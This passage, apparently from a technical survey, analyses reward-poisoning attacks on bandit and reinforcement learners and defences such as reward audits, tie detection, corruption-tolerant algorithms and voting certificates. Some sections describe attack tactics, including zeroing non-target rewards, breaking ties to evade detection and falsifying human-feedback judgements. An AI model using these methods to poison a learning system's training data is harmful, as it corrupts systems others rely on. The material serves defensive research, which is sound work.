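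A learner can also train against attackers that adapt to it. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) use a transformer that chooses actions by reading a record of past actions and rewards. They train it alongside a population of attackers, which learn to lower its true reward by poisoning the rewards it reads, while the transformer learns to infer the best action anyway. In bandit problems, where a learner in a single state repeatedly chooses among actions with random rewards, the transformer did significantly better against a learned attacker than standard algorithms, including some designed for contaminated rewards. It doesn't label individual rewards as false, so there is no separate filter for an attacker to evade. However, its training doesn't guarantee protection against attacks unlike those it trained on.

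### Paying to check some rewards

A learner with a trusted source of true rewards doesn't need to guess what a normal reward looks like. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a bandit learner that can use extra resources to see the true reward of its chosen action, for instance through an audit or a secure channel. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker sees each action and reward before deciding what reward to report.

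Without checks, an attacker can succeed by reporting the true reward whenever the learner chooses the target action and 0 otherwise. A good learner soon tries the other actions only rarely, so over $T$ rounds the attacker needs to alter only about $\log T$ rewards to make the learner's regret grow in proportion to $T$. Rangi and colleagues also prove that defeating UCB, a standard algorithm, requires contamination of at least order $\log T$.

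Their first defence, Secure-ETC, checks every reward while it explores. Once it has identified the best action with confidence $1-1/T$, it plays that action for the remaining rounds and ignores the reported rewards. If $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the average reward of action $i$ and that of the best action, the expected number of checks is at most of order

$$\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2},$$

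where $i^*$ is the best action. With two actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 1,400 checks, up to a constant factor. With a gap of 0.01 it is about 138,000. The regret has the same order as in a bandit without an attacker, however many rewards the attacker alters. Secure-ETC can occasionally keep exploring until the last round, so Rangi and colleagues also give a version called Secure-UCB, which mixes checks into ordinary play. No algorithm can keep regret to order $\log T$ with substantially fewer than $\log T$ checks.

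If the learner can check at most $N$ rewards and the attacker can alter all the others, the worst-case regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ actions is at least of order $T\sqrt{K/N}$. For two actions, a million rounds and 10,000 checks, this expression is about 14,000. Full recovery is therefore impossible if the cap on checks grows more slowly than $T$.

A learner can also use checked rewards to repair unchecked ones. Secure-BARBAR, another algorithm from the same paper, divides its checks equally among the actions and averages the checked rewards for each action. Later, it compares the average of all the observed rewards for an action with this trusted average. If the two differ by more than a tolerance, it moves the observed average to the edge of the permitted range. With 200 checks per action and 95% confidence, sampling error contributes about 0.10 to the tolerance, and quadrupling the checks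 halves that contribution. An attacker can still hide a shift smaller than the tolerance.

When the attacker must choose its changes before seeing the learner's action, Secure-BARBAR's regret is roughly the smaller of $C$ and $T/\sqrt B$, plus the usual logarithmic term, where $C$ is the total contamination, $T$ the number of rounds and $B$ the number of checks. Without checks, no algorithm can do better than order $C$. For a million rounds and 10,000 checks, the checks start to help when $C$ exceeds about 10,000, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. Rangi and colleagues obtain a similar bound for an attacker who sees the action first, but only if the learner knows $C$ in advance.

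### Which rewards to check

Auditing only the rewards that a system currently earns can miss the poisoning. If the attack reports 0 for every action except the target, the audit finds nothing once the system has learned to choose the target action, because the rewards for that action are genuine. The attack of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also leaves the target policy's rewards alone. In three simulated control tasks, the total change to the rewards levelled off in every environment that their theory classed as vulnerable, as the learner settled on the target policy and the attacker had less to alter.

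If the attacker alters 1% of steps, auditing 100 random steps has a 63% chance of finding at least one altered reward, and auditing 300 has a 95% chance. These chances fall during training because the altered fraction shrinks as the learner moves toward the target policy. The defender should audit early and include actions that the learner has stopped taking.

The cheapest Euclidean attack usually changes the target policy's own rewards too, so an audit of current earnings can expose it.

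### When no part of the data is clean

In the problem that Banihashem and colleagues study, the attacker could alter any reward in the table, so a filter has no rewards it can trust to learn from. Rangi and colleagues likewise conclude that, in bandits, if the attacker can alter every reward, no algorithm that relies on the observed rewards alone can keep its regret growing more slowly than $T$.

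The attack that changes the rewards least in Euclidean distance may still be detectable, because its binding deviations tie exactly, as $a_1$ and $a_7$ do in the seven-action example. An unaltered reward table would not generally contain such a tie, so finding one is evidence of an attack.

A tie for second place is stronger evidence of an attack when rewards can take more values. Suppose a genuine table has seven actions whose rewards are independent, equally likely whole numbers from 1 to 10. Among such tables with a single best action, about 33% have a tie for second place. With 1,000 equally spaced values instead of ten, about 0.35% do. If one table in a hundred comes from an attacker and every attack leaves a tie, the probability of an attack given a tie is about 3% with ten values and 74% with 1,000. Symmetry also produces genuine ties in environments with many states. If two states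 have the same rewards and the learner spends equal time in them, deviations from the best policy in those states may fall short of it by the same amount.

With a single binding pair, as in the chain, there is no tie to notice. Without outside knowledge, such as that the rewards depend only on the state, a defender cannot tell the chain's table from a clean one.

An attacker can also remove the tie by lowering $a_7$ to 6.9 instead of 7, which increases the size of the edit by only about half a percent, from 6.16 to 6.20. The table then lists 7, 8 and 6.9 for $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$. Without the tie, the worst-case defence produces a false certificate, as it does when random noise is added after the attack.

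### What certain detection would change

Even if the defender knew for certain that an attacker had poisoned the table using the smallest Euclidean change that achieves its goal, it could rule out only $\hat R$ itself from the consistent set. The remaining candidates include tables arbitrarily close to $\hat R$, so every policy's guarantee stays the same, and so does the worst-case defence policy. To raise its guarantee, the defender needs to know something about how large the changes were.

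Rangi and colleagues suggest studying a learner who can ask only whether a reward is corrupt, without seeing the true one. In the seven-action example, the defender would learn from these answers that $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_7$ are positive, but it would still choose the equal mixture and be guaranteed only $22/3$.

Detection does help a defender decide whether to hedge at all. With the defence parameter $\epsilon_D$, this decision depends on the size of the smallest gap, but a detector could provide better evidence. In the seven-action example, hedging raises the score by 4.33 if the table is poisoned and lowers it by 0.67 if it is genuine, so a defender who cares about the average score should hedge once the probability of an attack exceeds about 13%.

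Suppose 10% of tables are poisoned in this way, and a detector flags 80% of the poisoned tables and 5% of the genuine ones. The probability of an attack is 64% after an alarm and 2% without one, so the defender should hedge only after an alarm. The table below gives the average loss per table, compared with a defender who knew which tables were poisoned and hedged on exactly those.

| Rule | Average loss |
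|---|---|
| Always trust the table | 0.43 |
| Always hedge | 0.60 |
| Hedge after an alarm | 0.12 |

A defender who hedges only when the detector reports poisoning has no guarantee on the poisoned tables that the detector misses, and an attacker who knows the detector will aim for those. A defender who needs the guarantee should hedge regardless of what the detector reports, and the detector is then useful only as a reason to investigate.

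Detection is better than worst-case planning when most of the rewards are clean and the defender can check some of them, as in a bandit with audits. It also suits sensor faults and other accidents, which are not designed to pass the filter, and large environments where nobody can compute the consistent set. Worst-case planning is better when the defender receives a complete reward table from an untrusted source.

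### Checking one reward for each binding pair

The two approaches work best together when the defender can check a few entries of the table. Under the cheapest Euclidean attack, the true reward of a binding pair depends on its own $\alpha$ and no other, so a single exact check gives

$$\alpha_{s,a}=\frac{R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)}{\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)},$$

where the denominator is the share of time that the deviation spends in $s$. Checking every binding pair therefore recovers the whole true table, including the altered rewards of the target policy's own actions. The chain needs one check for its eight rewards.

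In the seven-action example, even one check raises the guarantee considerably. The candidates in the table are the rewards of $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ that still fit after the check.

| Reward checked | Remaining candidates | Best worst-case policy | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(7+\alpha_1,\ 8-\alpha_1-\alpha_7,\ 7+\alpha_7)$ | All three equally | 7.33 |
| $a_1$, found to be 10 | $(10,\ 5-\alpha_7,\ 7+\alpha_7)$ | Always $a_1$ | 10 |
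| $a_4$, found to be 3 | $(7+\alpha_1,\ 3,\ 12-\alpha_1)$, with $\alpha_1\le5$ | $a_1$ and $a_7$ equally | 9.5 |
| $a_7$, found to be 9 | $(7+\alpha_1,\ 6-\alpha_1,\ 9)$ | Always $a_7$ | 9 |

The same checks test the assumption about the attacker. If the attacker raised $a_2$ from 5 to 7.01, the defender would check $a_2$ first because it is the only action that looks binding. Finding a true reward below the listed one would prove that the attack was not the kind assumed. The defender, now knowing at least one true reward, should then discard the consistent set and plan against a budget instead.

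## Learning algorithms that tolerate a limited amount of any corruption

A defender who plans against a budget still needs the complete reward table and the transition model. Many learners have neither. They observe one reward at a time, for the actions they take, or receive records from another system. These learners can have a different kind of guarantee, which holds even if an attacker alters rewards, and often transitions too, in any way and for any reason, as long as the changes are confined to a limited number of episodes, a limited total amount, or a limited fraction of the data. The learner's loss then grows with that limit.

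### Online learners that do not know how much is false

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that acts in many episodes of $H$ steps each, for $T$ steps in total. The attacker sees the learner's action probabilities before each episode, and in $C$ of the episodes it replaces the rewards and transitions with any it chooses. The learner knows neither $C$ nor which episodes are corrupted.

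Standard learners are vulnerable because they explore early and then rely on what they found, so an attacker can do lasting damage by corrupting only the first episodes. The defence of Lykouris and colleagues runs several base learners in parallel. Learner number $\ell$ keeps each episode's data with a probability of about $2^{-\ell}$. If 1,000 episodes are corrupted, learner number 10 receives about one of them on average, so its estimates stay nearly clean, but it learns slowly because it sees only about a thousandth of the data. The low-numbered learners learn fast but are easy to mislead. Each learner therefore restricts the next lower-numbered learner to a list of actions that could still be optimal.

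This works easily when there is only one state. With many states, a misled learner can keep visiting places where the more careful learners have no data and so cannot correct it. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches to a more careful learner's policy in the middle of an episode. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret is at most of order

$$(C+1)\Big(\min\{\sqrt{SAT},\,G\}+AS(C+S)\Big),$$

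times a power of $H$ and logarithmic factors. The number $G$ is small when the best action in each state is clearly better than the others. Some loss is unavoidable. In the false episodes, the attacker can pay only for the actions that the learner is least likely to take, which costs the learner about $CH$.

The number of false episodes multiplies the usual $\sqrt T$ in this bound. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, made the corruption an additive term, but one that grows as $C^2$. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it to

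$$\sqrt T + C,$$

where $T$ is now the number of episodes and $C$ is the total size of the changes. Each episode adds an amount $c_t$ to this total, and $c_t$ is at least as large as the change in any policy's expected reward for that episode. The bound matches a known lower limit in its dependence on $C$.

Wei and colleagues start from algorithms that work when given the amount of corruption $C$, and run several copies with different guesses for it. Each copy's guess is twice the previous one's, and their method uses that copy half as often. If a copy with a low guess earns clearly less than a copy with a higher one, the low guess must be wrong, because with a correct guess it would have learned faster. The method then drops the lowest guess and starts again. The guesses begin at about $\sqrt T$, since the learner loses that much reward even on clean data.

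The table shows the bounds for a million episodes. Each episode's total reward is between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 1,000,000. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the environment.

| Bound | Corruption of 100 | Corruption of 1,000 | Corruption of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1+C)\sqrt T+C^2$ (Lykouris and colleagues) | 111,000 | No limit | No limit |
| $\sqrt T+C^2$ (Chen and colleagues) | 11,000 | No limit | No limit |
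| $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$ (Wei and colleagues, linear features) | 10,000 | 32,000 | 316,000 |
| $\sqrt T+C$ (Wei and colleagues, table of states) | 1,100 | 2,000 | 101,000 |

The last bound gets weaker as the environment grows, because its full version multiplies $C$ by a factor of at least $SA$. In an environment the size of the 18-state grid world, that factor is at least 72, so the bound exceeds the largest possible regret once $C$ passes 1.4% of the number of episodes.

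The third row is for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, which allows very many states. Wei and colleagues can also reach $\sqrt T+C$ there, but only with an algorithm that is too slow to run. With the efficient algorithm, corruption does more harm when it is concentrated in a few episodes. The corruption term is 10,000 if the attacker changes 100 episodes completely, but 100 if it spreads the same total evenly over all million episodes.

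### When every reward is false

If the attacker can change only rewards, a simpler argument gives a bound of the same form. Some learners have regret of order $\sqrt T$ against the best fixed policy under the *observed* rewards, even when those rewards change arbitrarily from round to round, provided the transitions stay fixed. The true regret exceeds this observed regret by at most the amount the attacker lowered the rewards of the policy that is best under the true rewards, plus the amount it raised the rewards of the policies the learner chose. Each amount is at most $C$, so the true regret is at most the observed regret plus $2C$.

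The learner does well on the rewards it sees, and the bound adds the largest error those rewards could contain, so the guarantee weakens as corruption grows. In the seven-action example with all rewards divided by 10, the attack lowers the reward of $a_1$ from 1.0 to 0.7 and raises that of the target $a_4$ from 0.3 to 0.8, so the corruption is 0.5 in every round. After a million rounds, $2C$ is 1,000,000, and the bound no longer rules out any behaviour.

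The learner settles on $a_4$ and loses 0.7 per round, as an undefended planner would. The worst-case defence, which mixes $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ equally, loses 0.27 per round. If the attacker had falsified only 1% of the rounds in the same way, $2C$ would be 10,000, or 0.01 per round, and the tolerant learner would lose far less than the mixture.

Corrupted transitions are harder to handle than corrupted rewards. Wei and colleagues cite proofs that no learner can keep its regret growing more slowly than $T$ if an attacker can change the transitions in every round, even when regret is measured in the altered environment.

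### A fixed share of false episodes

The attackers so far choose their changes before they see the learner's action. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers a stronger attacker that watches every step and can replace the reward and next state with anything in up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all episodes. The paper proves that for every algorithm there is an environment where, with probability at least one quarter, the algorithm fails to find a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$ of the best, which is a shortfall of $\varepsilon/2$ in score. The attacker does this by making one environment look like another with a different best policy, and more data does not help.

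Zhang and colleagues' learner uses natural policy gradient, which estimates Q-values by linear regression and moves probability towards the actions with higher estimates. If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this method finds a policy whose shortfall grows as $\sqrt\varepsilon$. If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, a few of them can ruin the regression, so the learner adds a filter. The filter finds the direction in which the episodes' contributions to the fit vary most, and drops the episodes that are outliers in that direction. The shortfall then grows as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For 1% corruption, that is 0.32 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants.

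The constants are large. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ideal starting conditions, the tabular bound for bounded false rewards is $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/0.1^5}$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is 45, but the highest possible return is 10. The bound becomes informative only when fewer than one episode in 2,000 has false rewards. The method does not need $\varepsilon$ as an input, but it needs episodes that start in a wide enough range of states and actions. A version that finds such starting points itself has a shortfall of order $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$, where $d$ is the number of features.

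The experimental results were much better than these bounds suggest. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural-network version on six simulated control tasks with 1% of episodes corrupted. The attacker flipped the sign of the rewards in those episodes and multiplied them by up to 64, choosing the multiplier that hurt each learner most. The unfiltered learner failed in every task, and the filtered one did about as well as without an attack. In another run, with a multiplier of 100, the unfiltered learner trained a two-legged robot to run backwards.

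On the hardest task, the unfiltered learner coped with multipliers up to 4, and the filter caught more false episodes as the multiplier grew. These results are encouraging, but each comes from three random seeds, and the attacker only tuned the size of a crude change and did not search for false rewards that would pass the filter.

### Records collected by somebody else

An offline learner cannot try actions itself. It must find a good policy from $N$ records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the attacker inspect the records and replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. They prove that the loss can be of order $dH\varepsilon$ however many records there are, even if the attacker changes only rewards and the learner chose which state-action pairs to sample. In a tabular environment,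 $d$ is the number of state-action pairs.

The dependence on $d$ arises because the attacker can concentrate its changes on one state-action pair. In an environment with 72 pairs, the rarest has at most 1/72 of the records, so an attacker who can change 0.5% of all records can change 36% of that pair's. At 1.4%, it can change all of them. With rewards between 0 and 1, changing 36% of the records shifts the pair's average by up to 0.36, so the true average could be the recorded one or 0.36 lower. If another pair's average lies exactly halfway between those two values, the learner cannot tell which pair is better, and a wrong guess loses 0.18. The proof repeats this at every step of the episode.

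If the records cover the whole environment well, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues comes close to this limit. It works backwards from the last step of the episode, estimating Q-values with a regression method that resists outliers, and does not need the value of $\varepsilon$. If the coverage is patchy, it also subtracts a penalty from the Q-values of rarely recorded actions, and the loss grows as $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The penalty depends on $\varepsilon$, so in this case the algorithm does need its value.

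Any algorithm that does well on all clean data will lose reward on some corrupted data. Suppose 1,000 records cover two actions. The first action has 100 records with an average reward of 0.75, and the second has 900 with an average of 0.5. If nobody changed the records, the first action is better. But if an attacker changed 50 of the first action's rewards from 0 to 1, its true average is 0.25. The records are the same either way, so an algorithm that does well on clean data must choose the first action, and it loses 0.25 per choice if the records were corrupted.

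The defender in the worst-case approach has the same difficulty with the threshold $\epsilon_D$, since an honest table and a poisoned one can look identical. An online learner can avoid this by trying both actions equally often. Even if the attacker's 5% of the records all belong to the first action, they then make up only 10% of that action's records, which is too little to hide a large difference.

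*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) extends such results beyond linear features. With total corruption $\zeta$ and $n$ records, the loss in the linear case is of order

$$\frac{Hd^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{d\,\zeta}{n},$$

and the paper proves that the second term cannot be much smaller. With ten features, a million records and $\zeta=1{,}000$, the sampling error is about 0.03 per step and the corruption adds only 0.01. With $\zeta=100{,}000$ the corruption term is 1, and the bound is empty.

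### Human feedback that is partly false

Some learners receive no rewards and have to infer a reward function from people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. False judgements then poison the reward indirectly. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) builds on offline methods for corrupted records. One of its theorems uses Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, whose error grows as the square root of the corrupted fraction.

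The theorem needs at least on the order of $H^{3/2}d^5/\varepsilon^3$ data points. For ten steps, ten features and 1% corruption, that is about three trillion before constants. The requirement rises as the corrupted fraction falls, because the sampling error has to shrink to match it. These worst-case figures do not predict what a practical system would need, but the proof requires far more data than any real collection of human judgements contains. The worst-case defence does not carry over to human judgements either, because it needs a reward table and an attacker who minimised the change to it. An attacker who falsifies judgements has to limit how many are falsified, not how much the inferred rewards change as a result.

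### Certification by voting

Another approach treats the learning algorithm as a black box. The defender splits the recorded episodes into parts by their position in the file, trains a separate policy on each part, and in each state takes the action that most of the policies choose. Training must be repeatable, so that the same part always gives the same policy.

An attacker who alters one episode changes one part and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading action to the runner-up. If the leader has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the attacker must alter at least $(n_1-n_2)/2$ episodes to change the decision. With 1,000 episodes in 50 parts and a vote of 34 to 12, the decision is safe against any change to 10 episodes. To certify the policy's overall behaviour, the defender needs a large enough lead in every state the policy can reach.

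A unanimous vote among 50 policies is safe against 24 altered episodes, or 2.4% of the data. The defender can raise this limit by splitting the data into more parts, but then each policy learns from less data and the votes agree less. The certificate guarantees only that corruption within the limit won't change the decision, which may be poor even on clean data. An attacker who edits the rewards in all 1,000 episodes can change all 50 votes, so the certificate gives no guarantee against that attack.

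### Which assumptions each defence needs

| | Worst-case defence | Tolerant online learner | Tolerant offline learner | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs limited corruption | No | Yes, but need not know the limit | Yes, and must know it if coverage is patchy | Yes |
| Needs the attacker's motive | Yes | No | No | No |
| Needs the transition model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Works with noisy, sampled rewards | Poorly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
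| Works with many states | No | With suitable features | With suitable features | With any learner |
| Allows false transitions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promises | A minimum score | A limit on regret | A limit on regret | Unchanged actions |

The worst-case defence is narrow, but it is the only one of the four that still gives a guarantee when the attacker may have altered every reward. The defender also knows that guarantee in advance, whereas a tolerant learner's regret bound depends on the true amount of corruption, which the defender usually never learns.

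When nobody attacks ($C=0$), the learner of Wei and colleagues has the ordinary $\sqrt T$ regret, so its average regret per round becomes very small over a long run. The worst-case defence can lose a fixed amount in every round, because even then it guards against an attack.

### Environments that cannot be steered cheaply

Sometimes the structure of an environment's rewards limits what an attacker can do. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues treat an environment as resistant to a target policy if the largest margin $\epsilon^*$ that the attacker can give that policy is zero or negative. For finite environments, this margin can be computed efficiently by solving a convex program.

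Suppose a shop can charge a low, medium or high price, with the medium price halfway between the other two, and the true rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The learner knows that the reward is a straight-line function of the price. An attacker wants it to choose the medium price. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so no false rewards that fit a line can make the medium price strictly best. If the learner instead treated the three prices as unrelated, the attacker could make the medium price look best by reporting rewards of 0 for the other two. Knowing the form of the reward function therefore works as a defence, provided the knowledge is correct.

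A learner in the same shop cannot resist an attacker who wants it to choose the low price. The attacker leaves the low price's reward at 0.2 and reports 0.1 for the medium price and 0 for the high one. These false rewards also form a straight line, and the low price appears best by 0.1. A learner that does well in ordinary environments must settle on the low price, because the reports are identical to those from an uncorrupted shop where that price is best.

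Corruption-tolerant learners are no exception, even though this attack looks small. If the learner tries the other prices 1,000 times in a million rounds, the attacker changes its rewards by at most 800 in total. But Wei and colleagues count the largest change to any policy's reward in each round, whether or not the learner chose that policy. The reward for the high price is false by 0.8 in every round, so by their count the corruption is 800,000 and the bound guarantees nothing. A defender has to check which of these totals $C$ stands for in a bound of $\sqrt T+C$.

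A learner can force the attacker to alter more rewards by continuing to try every action. The starting distribution that Zhang and colleagues require for their policy gradient method does this by repeatedly sending the learner to state-action pairs that its current policy would avoid. The attacker then has to falsify a fixed share of the episodes for as long as training lasts, and the learner recovers if the attacker cannot falsify that many. This exploration lowers performance during learning, which is why a no-regret learner gives it up.

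When each state-action pair has its own unrelated reward, the environment can resist only if there are limits on the rewards or on the changes. If the attacker can change each reward by at most $\Delta$, the margin in a discounted environment is

$$\epsilon^*=\frac{2}{1+\gamma}(\Delta-\Delta_3),$$

where $\Delta_3$ is a threshold that depends on the environment and the target. Below the threshold, the attacker cannot install the target cheaply.

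Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, with targets such as making a robot run backwards. These tasks are not linear, so they first trained a neural network to find features that make them approximately linear. Retraining the network could produce different features, which could lead the program to classify the same task differently. For each task, they collected 100 sets of features that the program classed as vulnerable and 100 it classed as resistant, and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes. The attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases and failed in 88% to 95% of the resistant ones, depending on the task and the measure of success. They caution that the theory does not guarantee resistance in the original, nonlinear task.

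A defender who already has a poisoned table cannot run this test, because the program needs the true rewards. A designer can run it before training, while the true rewards are still known. If the program finds a positive margin, the designer can look for features or reward limits that remove it, or plan to audit the rewards. The designer has to test each disastrous target separately, because an environment that resists one may still be vulnerable to another, as the shop's low price shows.
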